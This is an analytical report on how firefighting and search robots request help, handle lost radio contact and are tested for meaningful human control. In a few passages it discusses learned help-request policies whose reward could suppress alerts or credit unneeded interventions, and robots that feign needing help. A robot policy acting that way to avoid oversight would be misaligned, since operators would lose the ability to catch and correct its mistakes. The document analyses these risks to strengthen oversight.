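Jiang and colleagues built alternative software that learns to decide, at each moment, whether to let the robot continue or request help. Its inputs are the robot's recent movement and exploration, the time since the last alert, and a map of nearby obstacles. From these, it predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's intervention would help, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

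The researchers trained the software on 134 simulated missions, with additional interventions generated by a model of human operators. It learned from these records by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Each time step earned 1 point if the robot explored new area and lost 1 point if it did not. If the robot asked for help and a person's intervention increased the explored area by Δ, the reward was

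*r* = 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

An alert lost 1 point if someone intervened and the robot still made no progress. It also lost 1 point if nobody intervened and the robot made progress anyway, because the alert had been unnecessary. It gained 1 point if nobody intervened and the robot stayed stuck.

Later rewards matter too. For each of the two choices, the software estimates a value *Q*, which adds up the rewards expected to follow:

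*Q* ≈ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so rewards count for less the later they come. The robot asks for help when asking has the higher *Q*. The predictions of progress and helpfulness are extra training targets that help the software learn what matters, but the robot does not use them directly to decide. In practice, the robot asked mostly when it was unlikely to get further alone. At those moments, it asked more often when help was likely to be useful.

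The reward formula gives a high score to any successful intervention. If area is in square metres, an intervention that adds 1 m² earns 8.3 points, one that adds 5 m² earns 10.9, and one that adds 50 m² earns 11.0. The formula therefore does little to favour requests made when help would achieve most. It also rewards the software when a person intervenes and the robot advances, even if the robot would have advanced anyway.

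Jiang and colleagues tested whether help made a difference by replaying 40 moments in simulation, with and without an intervention. The robot explored an average of 7.7 m² more with help, though some individual requests may still have been unnecessary.

A simpler rule achieved much of the same benefit in simulation. Under this rule, the robot asked for help when its predicted progress without help was below 0.2 and the predicted helpfulness was above 0.2.

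| Area explored in simulation | Threshold alerts | Simple rule using the predictions | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With simulated expert operators | 199 m² | 219 m² | 232 m² |
| With simulated novice operators | 190 m² | 205 m² | 217 m² |

In both cases, the simple rule gave almost 60 percent of the learned policy's improvement over threshold alerts. A fire service might accept the smaller improvement in exchange for a rule that operators can understand and testers can check.

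### The trial with a real robot

Jiang and colleagues then had twenty people, mostly novices, supervise a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions, in randomised order: one without alerts, one with threshold alerts and one with the learned policy. Participants also had to keep checking pictures of objects the robot had detected, which drew their attention away from its driving.

| Average per session | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned policy |
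|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to a useful intervention | None | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert | None | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14 percent more area than with threshold alerts and 19 percent more than with no alerts. The policy's advantages in area explored, number of alerts, useful interventions and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in trust and recovery time were not.

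Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of eight useful interventions per session from threshold alerts and seven from the learned policy. About nine threshold alerts per session led to nothing, compared with about four from the learned policy. The improvement seems to have come mainly from removing useless alerts, which fits the lower workload. One participant said, "Great to have assistance while I was verifying objects."

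The result is encouraging because the software had trained only in simulation. But ten minutes is too short to show whether people stay alert through a long rescue, and experienced operators may benefit less. The trial also measured success by the area explored. Covering more ground gives a robot more chances to find victims, but it still has to detect them, and someone has to recognise what it found.

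### How expertise changes an intervention

The model of human operators came from an earlier study by the same group, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 27 people (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experts) to supervise a simulated robot in four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recording of the robot until they intervened, which they could do only once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much more the robot explored.

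Novices intervened earlier than experts, usually when they saw an obvious sign of trouble such as the robot stopping near a wall. Experts gave the robot more time to free itself. Even so, one expert thought they had intervened too soon in one tunnel, where the robot seemed about to correct itself.

The experts also placed better waypoints, which guided the robot away from where it had failed. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage that it could not easily get through. The robot explored more after interventions by experts and intermediates than alone, but novices' interventions made no significant difference.

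A robot that asks for help may not get good help. In one of the tunnels, the robot did better alone than when people intervened. Its main mistake came late, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few participants noticed.

Confidence was a poor indicator of skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experts 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. A robot that adapts to its operator should therefore use the results of past interventions rather than the operator's confidence.

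Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help, while more experienced people were more willing to step in without being asked. For a novice, the robot could suggest a waypoint and show why the nearest passage is risky. An expert may only need to know where the problem is. Novices could also follow the robot's suggestions when they are wrong, so training should include some bad suggestions.

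The findings about experts come from five people. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four runs as the work of four different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The researchers judged interventions by the area explored, a measure that favours operators who wait before stepping in. Waiting is sensible when the robot is stuck in an empty tunnel, but a novice who steps in early near a stairwell may prevent a fall.

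### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many unhelpful alerts that they respond slowly or stop responding. Ignoring some alerts can be a reasonable way to save time, but the operator may miss one that matters. In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that people tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. If operators treated help requests the same way, a robot whose requests were justified half the time would get answers to only about half of its justified requests.

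The learned policy made a request about every 56 seconds, compared with every 35 seconds for the threshold rule. Even at this lower rate, an operator would get more than 60 requests an hour. The trial was too short to show whether people would start to ignore them.

Designers can reduce fatigue further by giving requests different levels of urgency. A robot that has reached a dead end can put a silent notice on the screen while it tries another route. If it may have found a victim, it should sound an alert. It should also combine requests with the same cause, because an operator learns no more from ten alerts about one patch of rubble than from one. When operators repeatedly dismiss a particular kind of request, the fire service should find out whether they are right to do so.

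### Whether asking less often weakens oversight

A policy with fewer requests can leave the operator more attention for other work, including checking possible victims. But each request also makes the operator look at what the robot is doing. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that infrequent requests may reduce situation awareness, which their trial with the real robot did not measure. The lower workload therefore does not show that people could still oversee the robot well.

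The greater danger is that the policy will not interrupt a robot that is making good progress past a possible victim or towards an unstable slab, because its reward depends on covering new area. Requests for help with morally sensitive decisions and known hazards should therefore come from fixed rules that the learned policy cannot suppress. The policy can then determine when to request help with ordinary navigation.

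A robot that uses predicted helpfulness to decide when to ask for help becomes less likely to ask in situations where past interventions did little good, even when it is stuck. This avoids pointless interruptions, but it can also hide the need for better training, and operators would get fewer chances to practise where their help had been poor. A supervisor also needs to know that the robot is stuck even if they can't free it, because they might send a crew or another robot.

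In *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023) studied a different approach, performative autonomy. The robot acts less autonomous than it is, for example by asking for advice it may not need. The questions are meant to keep the operator aware of the task. In a rescue, however, unnecessary questions could cause alert fatigue, and an operator who found out that some requests were not genuine might hesitate over a real one.

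A regular check-in would serve the same purpose more openly. Every three minutes, for example, the operator could look at the robot's map for five seconds and say where the robot is heading, which would take less than 3 percent of their time. The check-in should wait if the operator is talking to a victim or handling an urgent request. Its timing needs testing, because it would not keep operators aware if they did it without thinking.

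The fire service should also review the times when the robot did not ask for help. Whenever an operator stepped in without a request, reviewers should check whether the robot should have made one. These cases reveal only the problems that a person noticed, so reviewers also need to look at a random sample of periods with no request or intervention. If requests fall while missed problems increase, the policy triggers too few requests.

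## Planning for lost contact and for several robots at once

A robot's request for help is useless if the radio link is down or the operator is busy with another robot. The robot then has to act on its own, so people can control what it does only by deciding beforehand what it should do in these situations.

If the link works but nobody answers, the robot can alert a second person, and it will still obey a stop command. It can treat the operator as absent after about 23 seconds, the time the handover budget allows for accepting a request. If the link fails, nobody can stop the robot remotely or tell it that a crew has entered the building.

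A robot usually detects a lost link because regular messages stop arriving. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes robots that broadcast their status every second. Most of one robot's messages, sent across hundreds of metres, reached the base station within 5 percent of the expected time. A robot that someone is steering should stop after about a second without commands. A robot that is driving itself can wait longer, since a short dropout doesn't affect its steering.

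The link can also fail in one direction, as when a robot is out of video range but still receives commands. The base station should acknowledge the video it receives, and the robot should treat missing acknowledgements as a loss of supervision.

### Four fallbacks

| Fallback | When it makes sense | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The dropout is probably short, and the robot is on firm ground and out of the way. | Fire or gas is spreading towards the robot, or it is blocking an exit. |
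| Return to the last point with signal | Distance or a thick wall cut the link, and the robot knows the way back. | Debris has fallen on the route, or a crew has come in behind the robot. |
| Go home | The battery is low, or the search is over. | The route home is also the evacuation route, or the robot would abandon a victim. |
| Continue inside approved limits | The area is large, and commanders are keeping crews out of it. | The robot finds a victim and keeps searching instead of reporting it. |

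No single response to lost contact is safe everywhere, so the robot needs several and an order in which to try them. On open ground it could wait ten seconds, return to the last point where it had a signal, and go home if there is still none. In a stairwell or doorway it should first move clear, because a stopped robot could trap the people behind it. In a fire it should skip the wait. It should continue the search without contact only if it has explicit authorisation.

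A robot that loses contact beside a trapped person needs a separate rule. The person may have been talking to a medic through the robot's speaker, and would hear the voice stop and then see the robot leave. But if the robot stays, nobody outside learns anything more. The fire service could have it play a recorded message saying that it is going to restore contact and will come back, then retreat only as far as the nearest point with a signal. Medics should help decide this before the mission, since the choice affects the person's welfare and the operator can't send instructions once contact is lost.

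### Emergency stops when the link is down

A wireless emergency stop can work in two ways. The robot can stop when it receives a stop command, but then nobody can stop it remotely if the link fails. Alternatively, it can move only while it receives a regular "safe to move" signal, so a failed link stops it. The second design protects people nearby, but every dropout halts the robot, so holding position is the only possible fallback.

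A fire service could require the signal wherever crews may be working and, if the EU's Machinery Regulation permits it, let the robot operate without the signal inside an approved, empty area. The robot should also have a stop button on its body and stop automatically when its sensors detect a person in its path, since neither safeguard depends on the radio.

With several robots, the operator also has to stop the right one. In the simulator that Jiang and colleagues used to study operators' expertise, the emergency-stop panel shuts down a selected robot. Selecting a robot takes time, and the operator may pick the wrong one, so a separate button should stop them all. That button has to stop each machine safely, since a drone that cut its motors in flight would fall and could hit someone below.

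### A sample advance authorisation

An advance authorisation states what the robot may do while nobody can supervise it. The example covers one ground robot in an imagined, partly collapsed office building, and all its values are illustrative.

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Issued by | The incident commander, at 14:10. The operator and every crew leader have a copy. |
| Starts | When the robot has had no contact for ten seconds. |
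| Area | Rooms E1 to E9 and the corridor between them. The stairwell and the fire exit are off limits. |
| Time | 12 minutes from the loss of contact, including the journey back. It ends at 14:50 in any case. |
| Permitted actions | Drive at up to 0.4 m/s, map, film, measure heat and gas, drop a relay, and play recorded messages. |
| Forbidden actions | Open doors, move debris, touch anyone, or choose between victims. |
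| Return to signal immediately | The robot detects a possible victim, the battery falls to the reserve for the journey, or heat or gas exceeds the agreed limit. |
| Stop and hold | A person is within two metres, or the robot no longer knows its position. |
| If the way back is blocked | Move to the nearest wall, leave a metre clear for people to pass, switch on the lights and keep calling. |
| If the robot does not return | Crews treat all nine rooms as unsearched. Nobody enters only to fetch the robot. |

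The authorisation has to expire automatically because nobody can withdraw it while the link is down. The crew leaders need copies for the same reason. They have to keep people out of the area until the robot returns or the time runs out, so giving the robot more time delays any search by people.

Part of the 12 minutes has to cover the journey back. If *T* is the total time and the robot allows *k* times as long for returning as for driving out, it has to turn round after

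*t* = *T* / (1 + *k*)

With 12 minutes and *k* = 1.5, a robot driving straight ahead turns round after 4.8 minutes, about 115 metres past the last point with signal. If it searches side rooms close to that point, it can stay out longer, because the journey back is shorter.

### How teams coped in the Subterranean Challenge

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge tested robots under these conditions. In its final in September 2021, eight teams sent robots through tunnels, mock city structures and caves in Kentucky. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots once they were inside. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that this rule was meant to minimise human intervention and pushed teams towards a high level of autonomy. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports that teams scored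 a point only when an object's type and location reached the scoring server.

Teams extended the link by having robots drop small radios, called relay nodes, along the way. In *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021), the first radio modules were so large that only the wheeled and tracked robots could carry them, which limited the range to about 300 metres. Later modules were small enough for every robot, including the drones. The team also had a separate link for calling back robots beyond the range of the main relays.

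Biggie and colleagues describe Team MARBLE, a University of Colorado team that gave each of its wheeled robots six relays. The software used the signal, the distance and the turns in the route to choose where to drop them, and the supervisor could also order a drop. The relays let the team's walking robots report finds without going all the way back.

Beyond the relays, MARBLE's robots kept exploring on their own and returned to signal range when they had three unreported finds, or after five minutes of exploring with one find unreported. A robot 120 metres out of range needs another five minutes to get back at 0.4 m/s, so news of a single find could arrive ten minutes late. That may be acceptable for a planted backpack, but with a living victim the robot should turn back at the first find. The MARBLE supervisor could adjust both limits.

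Robots from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also drove back towards the base to synchronise, which meant uploading their own data and downloading the other robots'. According to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, one robot could carry another's data along with its own, so they did not all have to make the trip. Each robot also had the shared map and could finish a branch that another had left unexplored.

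CSIRO's team found that directed autonomy worked best. The robots divided the operator's tasks among themselves, and each could work for several minutes on a single instruction, which helps when the communication link is poor.

In its final run, MARBLE found 18 of 40 objects in an hour and came third. Its supervisor took over the driving five times, for 18 minutes in total. Two of these interventions, through a narrow cave passage and through fog, led to eight of the finds. Another failed after more than three minutes because the link kept dropping while the supervisor tried to walk a robot down a staircase. Teleoperation may therefore be unavailable in the same places where a robot can't manage alone.

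Robots passed six more objects that their software did not report. Three were in places with no link to the supervisor. Information about the other three reached the supervisor, who missed it because of the workload. A better radio would have helped with the first three but would have made the supervisor even busier.

The competition was less demanding than a real rescue. Biggie and colleagues found the radio conditions easier than expected, no crews were working on the course, and losing a robot meant losing points, whereas in a rescue a lost robot could block someone's escape.

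### What an operator adds when the link works

Researchers at CSIRO and Monash University then tested how much the operator contributes. In the logs of four earlier hour-long cave runs, they found that operators had teleoperated the robots only 3.6 percent of the time. This suggested the robots might manage alone, so they ran 12 half-hour missions at a test site in Brisbane.

The missions formed six pairs. In the first mission of each pair, an operator had full control of three or four robots and could use teleoperation, waypoints or priority regions. In the second, the robots searched the same course on their own while the same operator watched and only confirmed their detections. Each mission had 16 objects to find.

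| Twelve missions | Operator in control | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| From detection until the operator looked at it | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| From looking at it until submitting it | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |

The total of 81 seems slightly too high. The lists of finds for the autonomous missions add up to 79, and the difference matches two objects that an operator confirmed just after one mission ended.

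Most of the operators' advantage came from a single pair of missions. A chair had narrowed a passage, and the robots found 7 objects by themselves, compared with 14 when an operator could help. One operator said afterwards that briefly teleoperating a robot past the chair, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have been enough. In three of the six pairs, the listed scores were equal. Operators therefore seem to matter less for steady improvement than for getting robots past the occasional obstacle that would otherwise close off much of the site.

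When operators had control, directed autonomy took up 70 percent of mission time and full autonomy 12 percent. The preprint gives teleoperation's share as both 7.6 percent and 1.25 percent, perhaps because one figure counts the operator's time and the other the time of all the robots together. It also gives an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds of teleoperation per mission, which is 6.8 percent of half an hour. All three figures are small, but anyone who needs the exact share would need to check the published version.

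Operators also rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they had control than when they only confirmed detections. They took longer to handle detections, too. The two delays in the table add up to about 3 minutes 24 seconds before a detection was submitted with an operator in control, and 1 minute 39 seconds without. The researchers had not asked for fast reviews, but a victim could wait nearly two minutes longer because the operator was busy directing robots.

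The comparison has several weaknesses:

- Both operators were experts with about 100 runs each, so it shows nothing about an ordinary firefighter.
- The operator-controlled mission always came first. By the second, the operator had already seen the course and the objects, which may have made confirming detections faster.
- People confirmed detections in both conditions, so even the "autonomous" teams depended on a person. In those missions the operator was not allowed to correct a wrong label or position, which may have cost the robots points.
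- The researchers had placed the radio relays beforehand, so the missions did not test lost contact.

There were too few safety-related events to show that operators made the robots safer. The events included a robot that pulled on temporary fencing and another that fell into a ditch. A safety observer with an emergency stop followed every robot, which would be impossible in a burning building.

### How many robots one person can supervise

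One estimate, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues used in 2005, compares how long a robot works acceptably without attention with how long the operator takes to help it:

maximum number of robots = (time alone ÷ time to help) + 1

If a robot can work alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can handle five robots. MARBLE's interventions averaged 3.6 minutes, which would lower the limit to two. These estimates leave out the time spent checking detections and talking to the commander.

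It also assumes that the robots need help one after another. If each robot needs the operator 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, then with four robots, at least two need help at the same moment about 5 percent of the time. With eight, it is 19 percent. Real robots' requests will overlap more often, because thick smoke can disable several robots at once.

Experience with search robots points to a similar range. The CSIRO and Monash study cites earlier research that put the limit at four to eight partly autonomous robots. One of the study's two operators thought four would be the limit for half an hour on a course of that size. In the missions with a fourth robot, the team travelled further but covered little new ground. MARBLE sent only four robots so that its supervisor could follow them all, and the supervisor still missed three objects. The supervisor of the 200 simulated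 robots in the wilderness search described earlier directed groups and judged finds but did not have to free individual robots, so that search does not contradict this range.

A better interface can raise the limit somewhat. In the early rounds, the CERBERUS supervisor used different computers for different robots. *CERBERUS* (2022) reports that the team then improved the interface for controlling several robots and changed how much data the robots exchanged with the base. By the final, the supervisor controlled all the robots from one computer. Showing the operator which robot is in the worst health, as Ramesh proposed, also spares the operator from searching through video feeds.

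None of this lets one person watch several robots at once. "As soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else," one CSIRO operator said. An operator also could not know about a motor fault until he checked that robot and saw that it hadn't moved. Even with a perfect radio link, an operator in this position is effectively on the loop for only one robot at a time.

The Brisbane missions showed only part of this problem because safety observers were there to watch for danger. One operator said, "I can offload that worry to them." Without the observers, the operator would have had more to do or would have overseen less, so a fire service shouldn't conclude from this study that four robots per person is safe.

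It would be more honest to treat a robot that nobody is watching like one that is out of contact. Until the operator turned back to it, it would work under an authorisation specific to that robot, with an area, a time limit and conditions for stopping. The operator would be responsible for sending the robot and for responding to its alerts, but not for every movement it made in the meantime. A robot close to crews or victims needs a person who is watching only that robot and can stop it. If nobody is free to do so, the robot should wait somewhere safe until someone is.

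### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

In the United States, the usual rules for commercial drones (Part 107) require the pilot or a chain of observers to keep the aircraft in sight, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an August 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how this requirement restricted some of the most useful flights after disasters, such as surveying long stretches of flooded highway and taking supplies to cut-off communities. Some companies already have approval for routine flights out of sight, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026).

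Part 108, a general rule for such flights, is late. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) calculated that an executive order required it by about March or April 2026, and doubted that the FAA would meet that deadline. The FAA sent the final text for White House review on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December, with a deadline that month (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the rule takes effect, a US fire service needs a waiver or another FAA approval for such flights.

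The European Union's aviation regulation, 2018/1139, does not cover search-and-rescue and firefighting flights that a member state is responsible for, unless the state chooses to apply it. A European fire service therefore has to check its national rules first.

What a drone does when it loses its link matters more when it is authorised to fly out of sight. A hovering drone uses up its battery, and one that lands where it is may come down on a road or on people. Many drones fly back to their launch point, but at a wildfire a straight route home may cross smoke or the path of a water-dropping helicopter. The authorisation should therefore set a return height and route, name a second landing place, and require enough battery to reach it.

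Citymesh's automated network in Belgium shows that such flights can be routine, but its flight total for 2025 does not show how often drones lost their link or what they did next. A fire service considering such a network should ask for that information and for the number of flights on which one pilot was responsible for several drones.

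## Testing performance and human control before use

A manufacturer's records may show how often its robots lost contact, but not whether a particular fire service's operators can take back control in time, so the service has to test that itself. It can do so in four stages, starting with recordings, where a mistake harms nobody, and ending with real incidents.

### A test plan in four stages

| Stage | What to measure | Faults to inject | Result that stops the project |
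|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed logs | How soon the control switcher reacts to each event, how many changes it proposes, and which morally sensitive situations the software recognises | Scanner noise, missing readings, delayed video | The software misses a hazard or moral decision on the agreed list. |
| Simulation | Time until the operator has control and acts correctly, situation awareness, workload, conflicts for control, and how often the operator catches the robot's mistakes | A moral decision the robot wrongly keeps, a mistaken takeover with a convincing reason, two help requests at once | Operators catch too few mistakes, even allowing for chance. |
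| Mock site with real responders | Stopping distance, victims found compared with their known positions, and results on the same course by teleoperation | A cut radio link, smoke in front of the scanner, a blocked way back, a commander's question during a handover | The robot fails to stop or leaves its approved area, or a handover leaves both parties steering, or neither. |
| Supervised deployment | Interventions by a second supervisor, reversed takeovers, unanswered help requests, gaps in the log | None during an incident. Crews rehearse faults in drills between incidents. | The robot makes a listed moral decision by itself, or reviewers cannot explain a near miss. |

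Before testing begins, the fire service should write down which results will stop the tests, because a team that has already paid for a robot may be tempted to excuse a failure. After a stop, nobody moves to the next stage until the manufacturer has fixed the cause and the robot has repeated the whole stage and passed.

Testers can replay logs in thousands of variations overnight. They should use recordings that the developers did not use to tune the software. A replay becomes less informative once the software proposes a change that the operator never made, because the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. A replay also can't show how people would react. Chiou and colleagues tuned their first switcher on recordings, but it was still intrusive when people tried it.

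In the simulation stage, the fire service's own operators use the real controls and screen with a simulated robot. Testers can give every operator the same collapse at the same moment and simulate accidents too dangerous to create physically.

The mock site adds the real robot, smoke, masks and radio traffic. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (Li, Dolata and colleagues, 2024) describes a field trial of this kind, with firefighters instead of students. A safety observer should be able to stop the robot at any time, but should not warn the operator. Testers should count a failure every time the observer steps in, since no observer will be there in a burning building.

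At its first real incidents, the robot should search only rooms that crews will search anyway. A victim it misses then still gets help, and the crew's search shows what it missed. A second supervisor watches only the robot and can stop it.

A software update can invalidate earlier test results. After each update, testers should replay all the recordings and repeat a sample of the drills before crews use the new version.

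### What the standard robot tests cover

A fire service can take some of its tests from published standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leads the development of standard tests for emergency robots, and the standards organisation ASTM International publishes them. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* describes a suite of more than 50 tests for ground, aerial and maritime systems. Each test has a procedure, a numerical measure, a definition of failure and an inexpensive apparatus that others can copy, so buyers can compare robots that different people tested in different places.

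NIST's assessments use 10, 20 or 30 repetitions, depending on how many fail. The usual aim is 80 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence, meaning a robot whose true success rate was only 80 percent would have at most a one-in-five chance of passing. For a fixed number of repetitions, this allows no failures in 10, one in 20 or three in 30.

That standard may be enough for climbing a ramp, but a stop button that fails one time in five would be unacceptable. If every run succeeds, the number of runs *n* needed to show a reliability *R* with confidence *C* follows from

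*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

The left side is the chance that a system with reliability *R* would succeed *n* times in a row. Showing 95 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence takes 59 successful runs in a row, and showing 99 percent reliability with the same confidence takes 299. *Confirming a Performance Threshold with a Binary Experimental Response* (Leber, Pibida and Enders, 2019) deals with pass-or-fail tests of this kind.

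None of ASTM's response robot standards appears to test handovers. In May 2026, ASTM's *Subcommittee E54.09 on Response Robots* listed 24 active standards and 28 proposed new ones. They cover topics such as stairs, gravel, radio range, endurance, video delay and indoor mapping, but no title mentions a handover or a change in the level of autonomy. *ASTM Increasing Response Robot Test Methods* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2016) reported ASTM's announcement that new tests would measure the reliability of "assistive and autonomous behaviors".

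The closest match is a search test, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Capabilities* (2022). The operator, who cannot see or hear the robot directly, steers it past at least 40 small printed targets and reads as many as possible. The course can be a fixed labyrinth, a maze whose layout the tester chooses, or a real building. The test measures how many targets the operator inspects, the finest detail they can read, the time taken and, except in the labyrinth, whether the robot returns to the start.

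The robot may use autonomous functions, but none of these results shows whether it or the operator was driving. A robot that handed over control smoothly once could get the same score as one that did so clumsily ten times, unless the clumsy handovers wasted time or led to missed targets. Restarting crashed software remotely doesn't count as a fault, although a crash during a handover could leave nobody in control.

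A fire service could adapt the test by letting the robot drive itself through the maze and forcing a handover at junctions the operator doesn't know about beforehand. Testers would record how long the operator takes to inspect the next target correctly, and compare the overall score with the score from a run without handovers. This would keep the advantages of a standard course while also measuring the handover, which the standard leaves out.

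### Scoring human control

A fast, accurate search does not prove that people controlled the robot. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman's *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (2024) proposes measuring control with an adapted form of the cascade method. The original method rates how well a system's behaviour can be traced to a person, and its developers illustrated it with an inattentive driver who has to take back control of an automated car.

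The method has four steps and uses a six-point scale. The first step scores how much control the operator and the robot each exercise, and keeps the higher score. The other three steps score the operator's involvement, ability to understand and interact with the robot, and understanding of their own moral responsibility. After each of these, the method keeps the lower of the new score and the running score. A strong result in one step therefore can't make up for a weak one in another.

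Verhagen gives an invented example with two operators:

| Step | Overloaded operator | Running score | Inexperienced operator | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control exercised by operator and by robot | 3 and 2 | 3 | 3 and 2 | 3 |
| Involvement | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding the robot, interacting with it | 4 and 0 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| Understanding of responsibility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

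The overloaded operator has a lower final score than the inexperienced operator but only one weakness instead of three, and a quieter interface might remove it. Verhagen and colleagues therefore recommend looking at all the scores instead of just the final one.

They also want to replace some of the ratings with measurements. The share of questions the operator answers correctly during random pauses measures involvement and understanding. Testers measure interaction by whether the operator steps in when necessary, and assess the sense of responsibility in an interview. They also check whether decisions followed firefighting guidelines, such as not sending crews into places hot enough for the materials there to ignite by themselves.

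Before proposing this version, Verhagen and colleagues discussed the method with five experts from engineering, law, human factors and computer science in an online focus group of about 90 minutes. Most of the experts valued the method, and none knew a better way to quantify traceability. But all five rejected a pass mark because they considered the scores too subjective, and they thought designers should aim for the highest score they can reach. One expert objected that a threshold would automate a decision that the score should only inform.

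The example supports them, because a pass mark of 1 would reject the overloaded operator and accept the inexperienced one, although overload may be easier to fix. A fire service still has to decide whether to use the robot. It can set pass marks for things testers can observe directly, such as whether the robot stops on command, and use the cascade scores to decide what to improve.

The focus group gathered expert opinion in a single meeting, and one researcher analysed it. This doesn't show that a high score predicts good control in a fire. The method also uses the lowest of several scores as the final one. Each score contains some random error, and the lowest tends to be one that this error has reduced, so the final score may understate how much control the operator had.

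In Verhagen's later experiment with 72 people, the most common weak point was understanding the robot, which determined the final score in 39 percent of cases. Poor interaction determined it in 19 percent of cases with the more autonomous robot and 1 percent with the less autonomous one. These percentages are more useful to a designer than the average score because they show which part of the system to change.

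### When the robot wrongly keeps a decision

The most revealing test of interaction is a robot that treats a morally sensitive decision as an ordinary one and keeps it. If the operator steps in, Verhagen and colleagues count a hit, and if not, a miss. When the robot rightly keeps an ordinary decision and the operator takes it anyway, they count a false alarm. The hit rate, or catch rate, is

catch rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

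Testers should record false alarms as well as the catch rate, because an operator who took over every decision would have a perfect catch rate but no time for anything else. Two of the experts considered the catch rate important for human control and false alarms much less so, because an operator who steps in unnecessarily still keeps the responsibility.

Before the test begins, someone also has to decide which decisions are sensitive. If the testers used the robot's own classification, the test could not reveal errors in it. Experienced firefighters could label the situations separately and then discuss those on which they disagree.

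Suppose 40 sensitive decisions come up in a series of drills. The robot passes 32 to the operator and wrongly keeps 8, and the operator catches 6 of those. People therefore decide 38 of the 40, or 95 percent, even though the operator catches only 75 percent of the robot's mistakes.

The two figures are connected. If *s* is the share of sensitive decisions the robot passes on and *h* is the catch rate, the share that people decide is

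*s* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

In the example, this is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95, and most of that total comes from the robot recognising sensitive decisions. If smoke made the robot recognise only half of them and the catch rate stayed the same, people would make 87.5 percent of the sensitive decisions, and the robot would make the other five in 40, which it should have passed to a person.

Eight mistakes are also too few to measure the catch rate well. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 35 to 97 percent. Lu's *Estimating Instrument Performance* explains how to calculate such intervals. The next table shows how the interval narrows if the operator keeps catching three-quarters of the mistakes. It assumes that each drill includes four sensitive decisions and that the robot wrongly keeps one in five of them.

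| Mistakes caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Sensitive decisions needed | Drills needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 35–97% | 40 | 10 |
| 30 of 40 | 59–87% | 200 | 50 |
| 60 of 80 | 64–84% | 400 | 100 |

If the fire service requires a catch rate of 90 percent, the first ten drills are inconclusive because 90 percent lies inside the interval, and the service should keep testing. If the catch rate is the same after 50 drills, the whole interval lies below 90 percent, and the project should stop. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is above 90 percent, the operators would have to catch 29 mistakes in a row, or 45 out of 46.

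This test takes longer with a better robot because mistakes are rarer. If the robot wrongly kept only one sensitive decision in 20, testers would need 200 drills to see 40 mistakes. They can reduce that to 20 drills by programming the robot to make two mistakes in each. They should vary the number and include some drills without any, because operators who expect two mistakes will look for them.

The intervals also depend on each mistake being an independent test, but someone who misses one may be likely to miss the next. In Verhagen's experiment, the share of sensitive decisions that people took over from the more autonomous robot varied between people with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. If firefighters vary as much, an average across ten of them could be off by about 20 points in either direction. A small service can avoid this problem by testing everyone who will operate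 the robot and looking at each person's results.

Testers should also ask why each miss happened. All five experts regarded a miss caused by overload as a sign that control was lacking. If the operator didn't realise that the decision was sensitive because the screen never showed the second victim, the designer is responsible. An operator who saw both victims but didn't recognise the choice may need more training.

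### How trials mislead

Much of the evidence on handovers comes from students, university staff and researchers' acquaintances. Only 7 of Verhagen's 72 participants had no gaming experience. These volunteers may learn the controls faster than many firefighters but know less about fires, so their results could overstate or understate how well firefighters would perform. A fire service can't calculate a correction for this, so it has to repeat the important tests with its own crews.

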